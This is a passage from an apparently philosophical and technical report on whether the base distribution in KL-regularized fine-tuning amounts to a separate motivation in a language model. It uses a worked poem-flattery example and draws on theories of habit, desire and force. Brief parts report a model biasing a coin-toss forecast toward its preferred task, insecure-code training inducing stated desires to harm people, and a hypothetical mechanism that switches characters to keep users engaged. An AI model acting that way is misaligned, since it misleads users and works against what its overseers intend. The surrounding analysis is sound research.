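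The formula for π* doesn't settle what the base distribution represents, because researchers in several fields have arrived at it while describing different things. In their theories, one factor represents what the agent wants. The other, the base distribution, represents a habit, the effort of thinking or a prior belief, depending on the theory, but never a second desire.

### A habit that reward can override

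In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "green" in red ink, and have to name the ink. They sometimes read the word instead, probably because they have more practice at reading. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, explain such errors with the mathematics of KL-regularized fine-tuning. Their simulated agent has a default policy, which gives each action a probability regardless of the agent's current goals. A coefficient λ scales the KL penalty for departing from the default, as β scales the penalty for departing from the base distribution. The best policy follows the token-by-token rule given earlier.

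Suppose λ is 1 and the default is to read the word 80 percent of the time and name the ink 20 percent of the time. If naming the ink earns 3 units of reward and reading the word earns nothing, the best policy names the ink 83 percent of the time. If naming the ink earns 5 units, the best policy does so 97 percent of the time. Piray and Daw's simulation reproduces this pattern as observed in people, who made fewer Stroop errors when a correct answer could earn them money.

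The penalty could also explain why overriding a habit feels like an effort. In this example, the penalty is 0.22 units of reward for always reading the word and 1.61 for always naming the ink. Piray and Daw trace it to a shortcut in planning rather than to a scarce resource such as energy. Planning is hard because the best step now depends on the steps one will take later. An agent that starts from soft assumptions about those later steps can plan with much simpler calculations, but the penalty comes with this simplification.

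The agent can learn its default from its own past choices. In one simulation, Piray and Daw trained the default on 1,000 rounds of finding a goal in one of four rooms. The trained default helped when they moved the goal within that room, but when they moved it to another room, the agent kept going into the old room first and did worse than an agent whose default weighted all choices equally.

Experiments with rats give some reason to think that such a default is more like a habit than a desire. The rats learned that a signal came before a certain food, and separately learned which response produced that food. When the signal appeared later, they favoured that response, although the signal did not change what the response would produce. They still favoured it after eating their fill, when a desire for food should have weakened. In Piray and Daw's model, the signal raises the default probability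 of the food, and when the food has no reward value the best policy is the default, so the bias remains.

On this reading, the poem model has one motivation, which came from the reward, and a habit of flattery that the motivation only partly overrides. The model would have no conflicting motivations, just as someone who makes a mistake in the Stroop task has no desire to give the wrong answer.

But candour may be a habit too. In Piray and Daw's theory, the reward side is goal-directed because it responds at once when goals change. They cite an experiment in which rats found food in two boxes at the ends of a maze, then received a shock in one of them, and on the next trial avoided the path to that box. A finished language model may not adapt this way. If the raters came to dislike candour after the poem model's release, its replies would stay the same. The model might then have two habits,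 an old one and a newer one, and no motivation. The o3 experiment described earlier shows that the reward side can be more than a habit, but whether that is true of the poem model depends on what its training strengthened.

### A price for departing from the usual choice

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) describes agents that weigh the value of a better choice against the information processing needed to find it. For example, an antelope would be eaten if it considered every escape route before choosing one. An agent of this kind starts with a prior behaviour, the probabilities with which it would act if it didn't deliberate, and changing those probabilities requires information processing.

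Ortega and Braun derive the cost to an agent of making an event of probability p certain. They assume that the cost depends only on p, that rarer events cost more, and that making a change in two stages costs as much as making it all at once. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is −c·log p for some constant c. They compare this with pushing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, which also takes work proportional to −log p.

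When the agent ends up with a spread of probabilities instead of a certainty, the cost becomes c times the KL divergence from its prior behaviour. The best policy then has the same form as π*, with c in the place of β. (Ortega and Braun use the letter β for the inverse of c.)

Under this theory, the poem model would have one motivation, to give only the replies that earn reward, and limited resources for deliberation. It would flatter 28 percent of the time because thorough deliberation would take too many of those resources.

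But departing from the base distribution doesn't seem to cost the finished model anything. A standard network does about the same amount of computation to write "Frankly" as to write "Lovely". Training changed the base model into π* once, at the developers' expense, and the model doesn't repeat that change in each conversation.

The cost would be real in a system that searched for its replies. With the poem's rewards, the editor who accepts or rejects drafts from the base model needs an average of 1.2 drafts for each accepted reply at β = 10, 3.4 at β = 1 and about 10 at β = 0.1. She reads more drafts the further π* is from the base. A network that has learned to give the same replies directly doesn't do this search, so a cost of deliberation can't explain its flattery.

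Economists have a related theory in which the scarce resource is attention. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider someone who doesn't know which option pays best and can study the options before choosing, as a firm interviews candidates for a job. Each unit of information costs λ, where information is the expected fall in the entropy of the person's beliefs. They prove that under the best strategy, the probability of choosing option i is proportional to

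exp((v_i + α_i)/λ),

where v_i is the option's true payoff and α_i is a weight that reflects how promising it looked beforehand. The weights don't depend on the true payoffs. The factor exp(α_i/λ) occupies the place of the base probability.

Suppose an editor replies to poets and wants only to send each one the letter that will help. Seventy percent of them need encouragement and the rest need criticism. The right letter is worth 1 to him and the wrong one 0, and λ, the penalty on attention, is 0.5. His best strategy has default weights of 0.76 for encouragement and 0.24 for criticism. He then encourages 96 percent of the poets who need it, but also 30 percent of those who need criticism. If λ doubles to 1, he encourages 84 percent of the poets who need criticism.

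The editor wants only to help poets. He is right about what most of them need but has too little time to read closely, so an observer might conclude that he is torn between helping poets and being nice to them. A policy can therefore have the same form as π*, and lean toward encouragement even where encouragement is wrong, without a second desire.

However, the editor's default and a language model's have different sources. His 0.76 is part of the best way to pursue his aim, given what he knows about poets. The base model's 0.6 for flattery came from how people write, and people flatter poets for many reasons besides helping them. The editor's letters also vary because he sometimes misjudges what a poet needs. The poem model can give different replies to the same poem with no new information about it, because a program draws its tokens at random.

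### A belief about text, or a wish to write as people write

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. According to PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, and desires function to make the world fit the mind. In Elizabeth Anscombe's well-known illustration, a shopper carries a list of things to buy, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the basket differs from the shopper's list, the shopper should change what is in the basket, but if it differs from the detective's list, the detective should correct the list.

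During pretraining, a language model's probabilities resemble the detective's list. When they differ from the text, the training program changes the network and leaves the text alone. When someone uses the model, the same probabilities work more like a shopping list, because a sampling program draws tokens from them and adds those tokens to the page. The network is the same in both uses; only the sampler is new. We can therefore explain what a base model writes with a forecast and a sampler, without supposing that the model wants anything.

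If the base distribution is a belief, the fine-tuned model may have one desire, to give the kind of reply that earned reward, and a great deal of knowledge about how people write. This interpretation fits much of what the base contributes. To criticize a poem, a model has to know grammar, vocabulary and what critics usually say about rhyme. A reviewer's command of word order doesn't compete with her wish to be frank, because she needs it to be frank in English.

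Knowing what people usually write explains why the poem model is fluent, but not why it still flatters. Someone who wants only to be frank, and knows that 60 percent of people would flatter the poet, can use that knowledge to predict what others will say and still criticize the poem. Either the model's belief is about which reply is suitable, as in the Bayesian reading, or something besides belief must explain the flattery.

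The source of the remaining flattery need not be a desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that defines desire by its role in producing action together with belief. He then asks whether desire is entirely different from belief and from belief-related states such as habits of inference. A woman who knows that her office has moved may still set off toward the old building out of habit, without wanting to go there or having a false belief about where her office is. The remaining flattery could be a similar lapse.

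Alternatively, the model might have a second desire, to write as people write. It would then have two motivations, which would conflict over the poem. But it is hard to say what this second desire would aim at. If the model wanted both reward and for each reply to be as typical as possible, it would never choose at random. At β = 1 it would give the mixed reply every time, as we saw earlier.

To produce π*, the wish must concern frequencies, so the model would have to want its replies to vary as people's replies do. A model that answers one user usually has no record of what it told the others, so it can't notice that it has flattered too often and adjust. It could only choose at random with suitable probabilities. Such a desire is possible, but a forecast and a sampler would produce the same behaviour, and we already know that the system contains a sampler.

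Giving the model new information wouldn't easily separate the two explanations. If a prompt mentions that the magazine's reviewers are harsh, a model that wants to write as people write should become harsher, but so should a model that only predicts text, because harsh reviews are now more likely to follow. It would be better evidence of a desire if the model took unusual steps to keep its text typical, such as looking up recent reviews before writing its own.

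### A population of characters

"How people write" covers many kinds of people, from flatterers to harsh critics. In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many such characters, because predicting a speech or a story requires modeling the speaker's beliefs and aims. In their account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

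The formula for π* shows how reward would affect such a cast. Let p(c) be the probability that the base model writes as character c, and let π₀(y|c) be that character's probability of giving reply y. Then

π₀(y) = Σ p(c)·π₀(y|c),

where the sum runs over the characters. Each character has its own normalizer, Z_c, which is the average of exp(r/β) over that character's replies. Multiplying π₀ by exp(r/β)/Z, and then both multiplying and dividing each term by Z_c, gives

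π*(y) = Σ [p(c)·Z_c/Z]·[π₀(y|c)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z_c].

The first bracket is the character's new share, and the second is its new distribution over replies. Reward therefore increases the share of characters whose usual replies score well and moves each character's replies toward higher reward.

The base distribution over replies to the poem could come from two characters, a friend and a reviewer. The replies, in order, are flattering, mixed and blunt. At β = 1, Z_c is 1.52 for the friend and 4.71 for the reviewer.

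| Character | Share in the base | Share in the optimum | Replies in the base | Replies in the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.46, 0.54, 0 |
| Reviewer | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.04, 0.17, 0.78 |

Combining the two characters gives the same base and optimum as before. The friend becomes less flattering but never blunt, because its base probability of a blunt reply is zero. All the blunt replies therefore come from the reviewer. At β = 0.1, the friend's share falls to about one in ten thousand.

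Marks and colleagues discuss a strict view on which fine-tuning only changes how probable each character is, as evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. In this example, the friend and the reviewer both give the mixed reply 30 percent of the time in the base, so changing their shares could not raise it to 38 percent. But if we divide the same base distribution into three characters who each give only one kind of reply, a change in shares accounts for the whole change in the replies. The formula works for any division, so it can't show that a network contains a friend and a reviewer.

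The formula also doesn't predict that the reviewer's gains will spread to other subjects. The exact optimum treats each prompt separately, so rewarding candour about poems has no effect on advice about cooking. The persona selection model predicts that it will, because training on a reply makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people. This broader change didn't occur when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request may just be following instructions.

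If the persona selection model is right, the base distribution may contain many motivations but is not itself one. The friend wants to spare the poet's feelings and the reviewer wants better poems. These aims conflict, but one agent need not hold both. A novelist can write a quarrel between a flatterer and a critic without feeling conflicted about flattery. In the poem example, only the reviewer opens a reply with "Frankly", and 86 percent of the replies that open with "Lovely" come from the friend. A motivational conflict would require both aims to belong to the same character, or to the network that produces the characters.

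So it matters whether the network has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature, which people who hold this view call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could stop doing so. At the other extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all the aims belong to the characters, much as the laws of physics have no aims although people do.

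On an intermediate view, training creates a simple mechanism that selects which character speaks. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the mechanism might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. In the formula, the character's share p(c)·Z_c/Z corresponds to such a mechanism, because it favours characters that earn reward, whatever they want. The reward could therefore produce a rule for choosing among motivations without any character being motivated by reward.

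One of their experiments compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. The prompt described a coin toss that would decide between a task Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it tends to avoid. The text stopped just before the result, in the user's part of the conversation, so the model was predicting the user's words and not speaking as the Assistant. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 gave a probability of 88 percent to the side that led to its preferred task and 1 percent to the other. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the prompt. The base model usually gave each side about 50 percent, which is the correct forecast for a coin toss.

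This suggests that the preference came from later training and that the base model had no preference about the outcome. It also counts against the view that the finished model is purely a simulator. But it doesn't establish that the network has acquired aims of its own, because the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the model simulates. Other evidence counts against the network being an independent agent. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would.

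### What theories of desire require

Whether the base distribution counts as a motivation also depends on how "motivation" is defined. The behavioral selection model has one of the most permissive definitions, in which a motivation for X is any pattern in a model that favours actions which, according to the model's beliefs, lead to X. X can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. By this standard the base distribution counts, and it contributes thousands of motivations, one for each regularity of grammar, spelling and politeness.

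Such a definition can help predict behaviour, but it makes counting motivations nearly pointless. It fits every possible policy, because one can attribute any action to a motivation to take that action in that context. A model that closes its brackets and flatters poets would have at least two motivations before any reward training, so it would no longer make sense to ask whether reward adds a second one.

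The most widely held philosophical theory also defines desire by action. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Under this definition, the base's tendency to flatter counts as a desire to flatter. The usual objection is that the theory would also count a woman who stutters as wanting to stutter.

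A more careful version requires a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring the thing about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. On this version, the model's flattery comes from a desire only if it adapts to the model's beliefs about what will flatter. Suppose the poet despises compliments on his rhymes but enjoys being told that he is misunderstood. A model that wants to flatter him should switch to telling him he is misunderstood, but a model with a habit of praising rhymes would keep praising them.

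Even this version may be too broad. The philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out that a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may, out of nerves, serve that way. His belief disposes him to do something he doesn't want to do. The example fits language models unusually well, because a model's expectation of some text regularly leads it to produce that text. A base model that expects a wrong answer to 17 × 24 will often write one, but this isn't evidence that it wants to be wrong.

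Some philosophers avoid the tennis example by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, where a state's function comes from the process that selected it. Pretraining selected the base's probabilities because they predicted text, so at that stage they don't count as desires. But during reward training, the penalty acted on replies the model itself produced, and it favoured parameters that kept those replies close to the base. By preserving the leaning toward flattery, the penalty may have given it the function of producing flattery. If so, the base distribution became a motivation only when developers began to train the model away from it.

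Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes a rival theory that he has defended himself, later with Nomy Arpaly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory holds that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. In people, Schroeder identifies the mechanism with the brain's dopamine system. On this view, action and pleasure are normal effects of desire but not part of its nature.

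Reward training is reward-based learning, so the theory seems to apply directly, but its implications depend on what counts as part of the learner. If the learner includes the reward model and the comparison with the frozen copy, it desires both well-rated replies and replies that are likely under the base. If the learner is only the network being trained, it has neither desire, because its own representations don't drive the learning. After release, when the parameters no longer change, the network would have no desires unless one counts what it learns within a conversation.

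That last result is awkward for the theory, because it implies that an agent that spends hours writing software, testing it and changing its plans wants nothing if nobody is updating its parameters. People learn the concept of desire from what others do and feel, not from how those others learn. De Font-Reaulx also questions whether the signal that teaches an agent must be what the agent wants. He compares rewards to light on the retina, which gives us information about distance, though we perceive the distance and not the light. On his account, biological reward signals are evidence about a deeper value that the mind tries to pursue. The same might be true of a language model, in which case the fact that the score and the penalty shaped the model would not show that it wants either of them.

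According to Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its sufficiently complex behaviour, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour. Beliefs and desires are attributed together, and the desires are the goals that the system's actions would promote if its beliefs were true.

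An interpreter of the poem model would look for the package that makes the best sense of everything the model does. Flattering one user and criticizing the same poem for the next doesn't steadily promote either kindness or candour. The interpreter might do better to attribute a single wish to help the poet, and treat the variation as noise or uncertainty about what helps. The base distribution would then not count as a motivation. It would count if the model flattered more purposefully, for example by being kind whenever a poet seemed upset and frank otherwise. But probabilities for a single prompt can't reveal whether the model's replies depend on the poet's mood.

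Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence that behaviour, and the result may be a patchwork of competing dispositions with no clear order of priority. An interpreter who found only a patchwork would have grounds to doubt that the model had any motivations, and so wouldn't count one from the base and another from the reward.

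They suggest two replies. One is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursues it differently in different conversations, which would favour a single motivation. The other is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the same model wants to win when playing chess but doesn't care about chess when writing verse. Under the second proposal, a model that flatters one poet and is blunt with another could contain both motivations without any agent having to choose between them.

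## Do two motivations survive being combined into one tendency to act?

Suppose the base distribution did give the poem model a motivation to flatter, and reward training gave it a motivation to be frank. Training also combined the two into a single set of probabilities. Both motivations might still be there, or they might have merged into a third that differs from both. The same question arises for people, such as the woman torn between honesty and kindness over her friend's poem. She ends up doing one thing, but her action might come from two wants or from a single want that the two produced.

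### Hume on contrary passions

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought two motivations might or might not survive being combined. His *Of benevolence and anger* compares ideas to solid bodies, which can sit side by side but never occupy the same place. It compares passions to colours, which can blend so completely that "each of them may lose itself". A painter can make green by mixing blue and yellow, but nobody looking at the green can pick out either one.

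Opposing passions don't always blend. In *Of the Passions*, Hume says the outcome depends on how their objects are related. A man who loses a lawsuit on the day his son is born alternates between grief and joy, and neither passion affects the other. If a single event has a good side and a bad side, the two passions can destroy each other, as an acid and an alkali do, and leave him calm.

An uncertain event instead makes the imagination alternate between two prospects, since the event can't both happen and fail to happen. But passions change more slowly than the imagination. Hume compares them to a plucked string, which keeps sounding after the stroke. The joy from one prospect therefore overlaps with the grief from the other, and together they produce hope or fear. He compares this mixture to oil and vinegar, which never fully unite.

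Hume's evidence that fear contains both passions is that it changes with the probability of the bad outcome. As that outcome becomes more likely, fear turns by degrees into grief, and as it becomes less likely, fear turns into hope and then joy. He thinks no stronger proof is possible, but varying the ingredients of a mixture shows only that they determine the result, not that they are still present in it. Lukewarm water also gets warmer as one adds more hot water, even though the hot and cold water no longer exist separately in it.

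The comparison with acid raises a different difficulty. Hume writes that when pride meets humility, the stronger passion loses as much strength as the weaker one had, and only the surplus continues to operate. Suppose one woman has a strength-5 wish to be frank and a strength-3 wish to be kind, and another has only a strength-2 wish to be frank. If opposed wishes always cancelled, both women would end up in the same state, with a strength-2 wish to be frank. *Acali and Acid, Oil and Vinegar*, a study of Hume, asks how conflict is possible in a theory where dominant passions "swallow" weaker ones.

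The two women seem to differ, and we could test whether they do. If their friend convinced each of them that his feelings don't matter, the woman with two wishes should become much franker, because her wish to be kind would no longer hold her back, while the other should stay as she was.

### Are component forces real?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in physics, and the rule for adding forces has long served as a model for the mind. Massin's *The Composition of Forces* lists desires, motives and moral duties among the things that writers have tried to understand this way.

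Suppose gravity pulls a falling apple down with a force of 1 newton and the air pushes it up with 0.4 newtons. Physicists add these component forces to get the resultant, 0.6 newtons downward, and calculate the apple's acceleration from that. It is not obvious whether one force acts on the apple (the resultant), two (the components) or all three.

Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, argues that only the resultant force exists. People add numbers when they calculate, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." She rejects John Stuart Mill's view that causes acting together each have their full effect, so that a body pushed north and east moves as far in each direction as that push alone would have carried it. Cartwright answers that a journey that always heads north-east has no purely northward journey as a part. Her clearer case is a body pulled equally to the left and to the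 right, which stays where it is even though Mill's account implies that it has moved several feet both ways.

Lewis Creary replied that the components are real and the resultant is only a mathematical summary of them. Wilson (2009) explains in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* that, on Creary's view, the law of gravity describes one of the forces present, and Newton's second law describes what all the forces present do together. Creary also rejected a compromise that Cartwright had considered, on which gravity is a power that bodies have but may fail to exercise. He objected that an unexercised power does nothing to explain how fast the bodies accelerate. Cartwright later granted that he might be right about forces, but she doubted that his answer would work for causes in general, because few sciences have a rule for combining influences that applies from one case to the next.

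Wilson agrees with Cartwright's conclusion but objects that her argument relies on Mill's example, which is about motions, and forces might have parts even if the motions they cause do not. Wilson argues instead that component forces would lead to double causation. The resultant is enough to cause the apple's acceleration, and so are the two components together. If all three forces exist, every such acceleration has two complete causes, like a death from two bullets that were each fatal. Wilson avoids this by denying that the components exist.

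Massin avoids it by denying that the resultant is something extra. He identifies the resultant with the components that don't prevent one another from accelerating the body. For the apple, that would be 0.6 newtons of gravity's pull, while the other 0.4 newtons and the push of the air block each other. Forces that block each other still stretch or compress the body. For example, the resultant is zero both for a rope lying on the grass and for a rope held still in an evenly matched tug-of-war, but the tug-of-war rope is stretched taut.

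Massin's theory suggests a better account of the two women than cancellation does. Both have a surplus of 2 in favour of frankness, but in one of them 3 units of each wish also block each other, which may show as strain or hesitation.

### What carries over to motives

The worry about double causation also applies to motives, but it is less serious there. If a woman's overall inclination to be frank is enough to make her speak, her separate wishes may seem to cause nothing. With forces, Wilson has a reason to keep the resultant, since Newton's second law seems to include it. No comparable law of psychology requires an overall inclination in addition to the wishes, so the inclination may simply be the wishes taken together.

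The tautness of the rope also has a counterpart in motivation, and it is the best reason to believe that both motives exist. If an outweighed wish affects what someone notices, how long she hesitates or what she does afterwards, it has effects that her overall inclination doesn't explain.

The independent evidence that physicists have for each component doesn't carry over to motives. Physicists can calculate gravity from the masses of the Earth and the apple, and the push of the air from the apple's speed and shape, before they add the two forces. Forster (1988) describes a criterion on which we should believe in theoretical entities if the facts they explain determine their magnitudes. He says that, on Cartwright's view, this favours resultants over components. A resultant of 0.6 newtons fits opposing components of 1 and 0.4 newtons, but it also fits 10 and 9.4. Similarly, someone who knows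 only how often a person is frank can't work out how strong each of her motives is.

The tilted optimum has an exact rule of addition, which most psychology lacks. In the poem example at β = 1, the base contributes −1.79 to the log-odds of bluntness over flattery and the reward contributes 2, so the total is 0.21. This rule doesn't establish that the model contains a pull of each size, because forces also add exactly and philosophers still disagree about whether the component forces exist. Unlike the Earth and the air, which are both there while the apple falls, the reward model plays no part when the finished model replies to a user.

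### Conflicts that a ranking leaves out

The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that even in people, some apparent conflicts of desire are really a single ranking of outcomes. Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* discusses his example of someone who would like wine with dinner but goes without because he has logic exercises to mark afterwards. He ranks an evening of marking without wine first, an evening with wine but no marking second, and an evening with neither last. On Jackson's account, he finds the wine attractive only in the sense that he prefers the second evening to the last, and he has no conflict because these preferences are consistent.

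Feldman and Hazlett reply that some people have no such ranking. Someone deciding whether to have a child may have good reasons on both sides and judge neither choice better. Feldman and Hazlett use the word "ambivalence" only for inconsistent desires that the person has not resolved by judging one choice better.

The philosopher Derek Baker raises a problem that would remain even if everyone had a complete ranking. Most conflicts between desires arise only from circumstances. In *Problems of the Self*, Williams describes a thirsty man who is too comfortable to get up, and whose conflict would end if someone brought him a drink. But Baker argues that some pairs of desires could not both be satisfied in any possible situation, and his main example is the desire for a challenge for its own sake. A climber may want a hard climb because it is hard, and also hate the cold and the pain that make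 it hard. Removing the cold and the pain would not satisfy both desires, because the climb would no longer be a challenge.

Baker concludes that this kind of ambivalence is a problem for any attempt to reduce desires to preferences between options. Comparing the climber's preferences for the climb with and without the hardship would not measure how much she hates the hardship, because the easier climb also lacks the challenge she wants. Her choices show which desire is stronger, but may not show how strong either one is. If Baker is right, two people could have the same preferences but different desires, so choice probabilities alone could not establish what someone wants.

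Razinsky, in *The Behavioral Conflict of Emotion*, argues that conflicts between motivations show in what people do, although no pair of opposed behaviours defines them. Her example is Peter, who longs to see his former girlfriend Sandra and also dreads it. If his longing were only a disposition to meet her, and his dread only a disposition to avoid her, it would be hard to see how he could have both. But a desire disposes people to do much more than satisfy it. Someone who wants an apple may buy one, or may just look enviously at somebody else's. Peter might want to phone Sandra, shrink from it, and end up leaving the house with the answering machine on.

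Sometimes a person can act on both attitudes at once. Razinsky mentions someone who both loves and dislikes another person, and who makes a habit of meeting that person only when others are present. This partly satisfies both the wish to be close and the wish to keep away.

She warns that opposed inclinations are not enough for mixed feelings. Peter may be inclined both to smile at Sandra and not to, either because he has mixed feelings about her or because he is delighted to see her but has an aching jaw. Which it is depends on how the inclinations connect with the rest of his attitudes and conduct.

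In *Mental Conflict*, Razinsky also writes that one can describe ambivalence either as two attitudes or as one attitude full of tension. A man who both loves and hates his mother has two attitudes toward her, but he also has a single view of her as someone he loves and finds hateful. If that is right, proving that the poem model had only one motivation would not show that it was free of conflict, since the conflict might be part of that motivation.

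### What a losing desire leaves behind

Beliefs can also conflict, so a test for conflicting motivations should distinguish desires from beliefs. Williams's "Ethical Consistency" offers such a test. Suppose someone believes that a certain man is a Conservative and that he became a minister in October 1964, then learns that no Conservative became a minister that month. This discovery weakens at least one of the beliefs, because to believe something is to believe that it is true, and the two beliefs can't both be true. Discovering that two desires conflict doesn't in itself weaken either of them. For example, the thirsty man still wants his drink just as much after learning that it is in the next room.

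Beliefs and desires also differ after a decision. Someone who decides that a belief is false gives it up, but a desire they decide against can come back as a desire for something similar or, if the opportunity has gone for good, as regret. Williams admits that people sometimes regret losing a belief, as a father does when he has to accept that his son went down with a ship. But the father feels regret because he wanted his son to be alive, not because he believed that he was.

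Williams thinks that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. Someone who neglects one person's claim to meet another's may later try to make it up to the first person, even if she is sure she chose well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) illustrates the point with a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat. He saves as many lives as he could have but is tormented afterwards by what he did, and he can feel this torment without doubting that he was right.

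In this report, "remainder" means whatever an outweighed motivation leaves behind in this way. A person can have a remainder without still thinking well of what they gave up. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, considers it obvious that desires can persist after we judge their objects worthless.

Razinsky objects that Williams concentrates on people who act on one side of a conflict and feel the other only in regret or in making amends. In her example of meeting someone only in company, both sides shape the main action and neither has simply lost. People can also make peace with what they gave up. A remainder such as regret is therefore good evidence of a second motivation, but its absence is weak evidence against one.

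### Three tests

These arguments suggest three tests for whether an agent still has two motivations after they have combined to produce one tendency to act.

- **Separate states:** the agent has a distinct state corresponding to each motivation.
- **Separate variation:** each state can grow, shrink or disappear while the other stays the same.
- **Remainder:** when one motivation loses, it goes on affecting the agent, for example through regret or a search for a substitute.

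Having two motivations means, in part, having separate states. Variation and remainder are ways to find out whether an agent has them.

We have to vary the agent's present states. Changing the ingredients before they are mixed, as Hume does with fear, would give the same result for lukewarm water. Varying the things the agent wants isn't enough either, because the climber's challenge and her hardship can't be separated, even though she might stop hating the cold and still want the challenge.

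A belief and a desire can also vary separately, as they do in the man who carries an umbrella, so this test can detect two states without showing that both are motivations. The test for a remainder helps show whether both are motivations and, less sharply, helps separate desires from habits. A woman who sets off for her old office out of habit may do so again the next day, but failing to get there won't make her look for a substitute.

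### The tests applied to the bare distribution

Considered only as a distribution, the tilted optimum for the weak poem at β = 1 is three numbers, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A distribution has no states of its own, so it could at most support an inference about the states of whatever produces it. These numbers don't support an inference to two states, because they can be factored in many ways, some of which contain no opposition. By the criterion Forster describes, we have no more reason to believe in the factors than in components of 10 and 9.4 newtons.

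On paper, removing the reward gives back the base distribution, and replacing the base with a uniform distribution leaves the rescaled reward factor. But both calculations start from a base and a reward that the combined distribution doesn't contain, and each produces a new distribution. They show what went into the policy, whereas the test of the two women changed a wish that one of them still had.

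To check for a remainder, suppose the model has been blunt in ten separate conversations about the poem. Under the optimum, the probability of flattery in the eleventh is still 0.28, because the draws are independent. If flattery were an unsatisfied desire, one might expect it to have become more likely.

Independent conversations may be an unfair place to look, since they give the model no chance to make amends. A remainder might instead appear later in the same reply. Suppose that every reply consists of a verdict and a closing line, and that the reward depends only on the verdict. Closing lines that follow the same verdict then earn equal rewards, so they keep their base proportions, as equally correct answers do:

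π*(closing | verdict) = π₀(closing | verdict).

If 70 percent of the base model's blunt verdicts end by consoling the poet, then so do 70 percent of the optimum's. This frequency is the same at every β, whether training has made bluntness slightly more common or almost certain, so it doesn't measure how strongly flattery was overruled, even if the consolation looks like a trace of suppressed flattery. The consolation reflects how people write after they have been blunt. Some of them may well have felt a conflict and tried to make up for their harshness, but that conflict was theirs, not the model's. If the raters also reward consolation, it will become more common, and we still won't need an outweighed motivation to explain it.

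The distribution gives no evidence of two motivations on any of the tests, but this is not evidence that the model has only one. An ambivalent critic and a loaded die could both produce 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the tests would still have different results for them because of what is inside each. Testing a trained model for two motivations therefore means testing its network.

### Is random sampling a kind of wavering?

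The poem model isn't wavering in Hume's sense when it flatters one user and is blunt with the next, though it can look indecisive. In Hume's account, the mind returns to each prospect before the feeling from the other has died away, so each view affects the next. The program draws each reply in a separate conversation, so no draw affects the others.

Randomness and conflict can also be separate in people. Feldman and Hazlett imagine someone who wants an éclair because it is delicious and wants not to eat it because it is unhealthy. If she can't decide which would be better, she may toss a coin. The coin settles what she does and supplies the randomness, but she is as ambivalent as before. The ship's officer, by contrast, may act without any hesitation and still be deeply conflicted.

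Developers can remove the randomness from a language model's replies without changing the network, by setting the sampling program to take the most probable token at every step. The poem model then always opens with "Lovely" and continues with the mixed reply, because each is the more probable choice at its step. The network still computes the same probabilities at these steps. If the variety in its replies had been wavering, a setting outside the network would have ended the wavering.

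A single reply is a better place to look for wavering. Each token affects the ones after it, so a reply might begin with praise, turn to criticism and then back away from it. But reviewers often write like this on purpose, and a model that has learned the pattern can reproduce it without being undecided.

### Is the mixed reply a compromise?

The mixed reply, which admires an image in the poem and criticizes the rhymes, is more likely under the optimum than under either the base or the rescaled reward factor. That looks like a compromise between a wish to flatter and a wish to be frank.

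The mixed reply is a compromise in an arithmetical sense, because it does well by having moderate support from both factors. But the calculation uses only the reply's base probability and reward, not its content. If a remark about the poet's handwriting replaced the mixed reply, with the same base probability (0.3) and reward (1), the optimum would also give it a probability of 0.38, and nobody would call that remark a compromise between kindness and honesty.

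The content of the mixed reply doesn't prove a compromise either. A critic who only wanted to be accurate would write the same thing if the image was good and the rhymes were bad. Meeting someone only in company is a compromise because the person does it both to be near them and to keep a distance. We would need to know that the model gives the mixed reply for two such reasons to call it a compromise in this sense.

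The probabilities for a single poem fit a critic who cares only about accuracy and one who is also trying to be kind equally well. Changing the poem could give some evidence about which critic it is. If the image were as bad as the rhymes, the first critic would stop praising it, while the second would look for something else to praise, perhaps the title or the poet's courage in sending the poem.

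## Is a tradeoff the model's own if a designer set its rate?

Even if the mixed reply is a real compromise, in which the poem model gives up some candour for kindness, the compromise may not be the model's own. Developers chose β before any user asked about a poem, and the model had no part in the choice. Similarly, an editor who tells a reviewer exactly how much praise to put in each review has made the tradeoff for him.

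### How developers choose β

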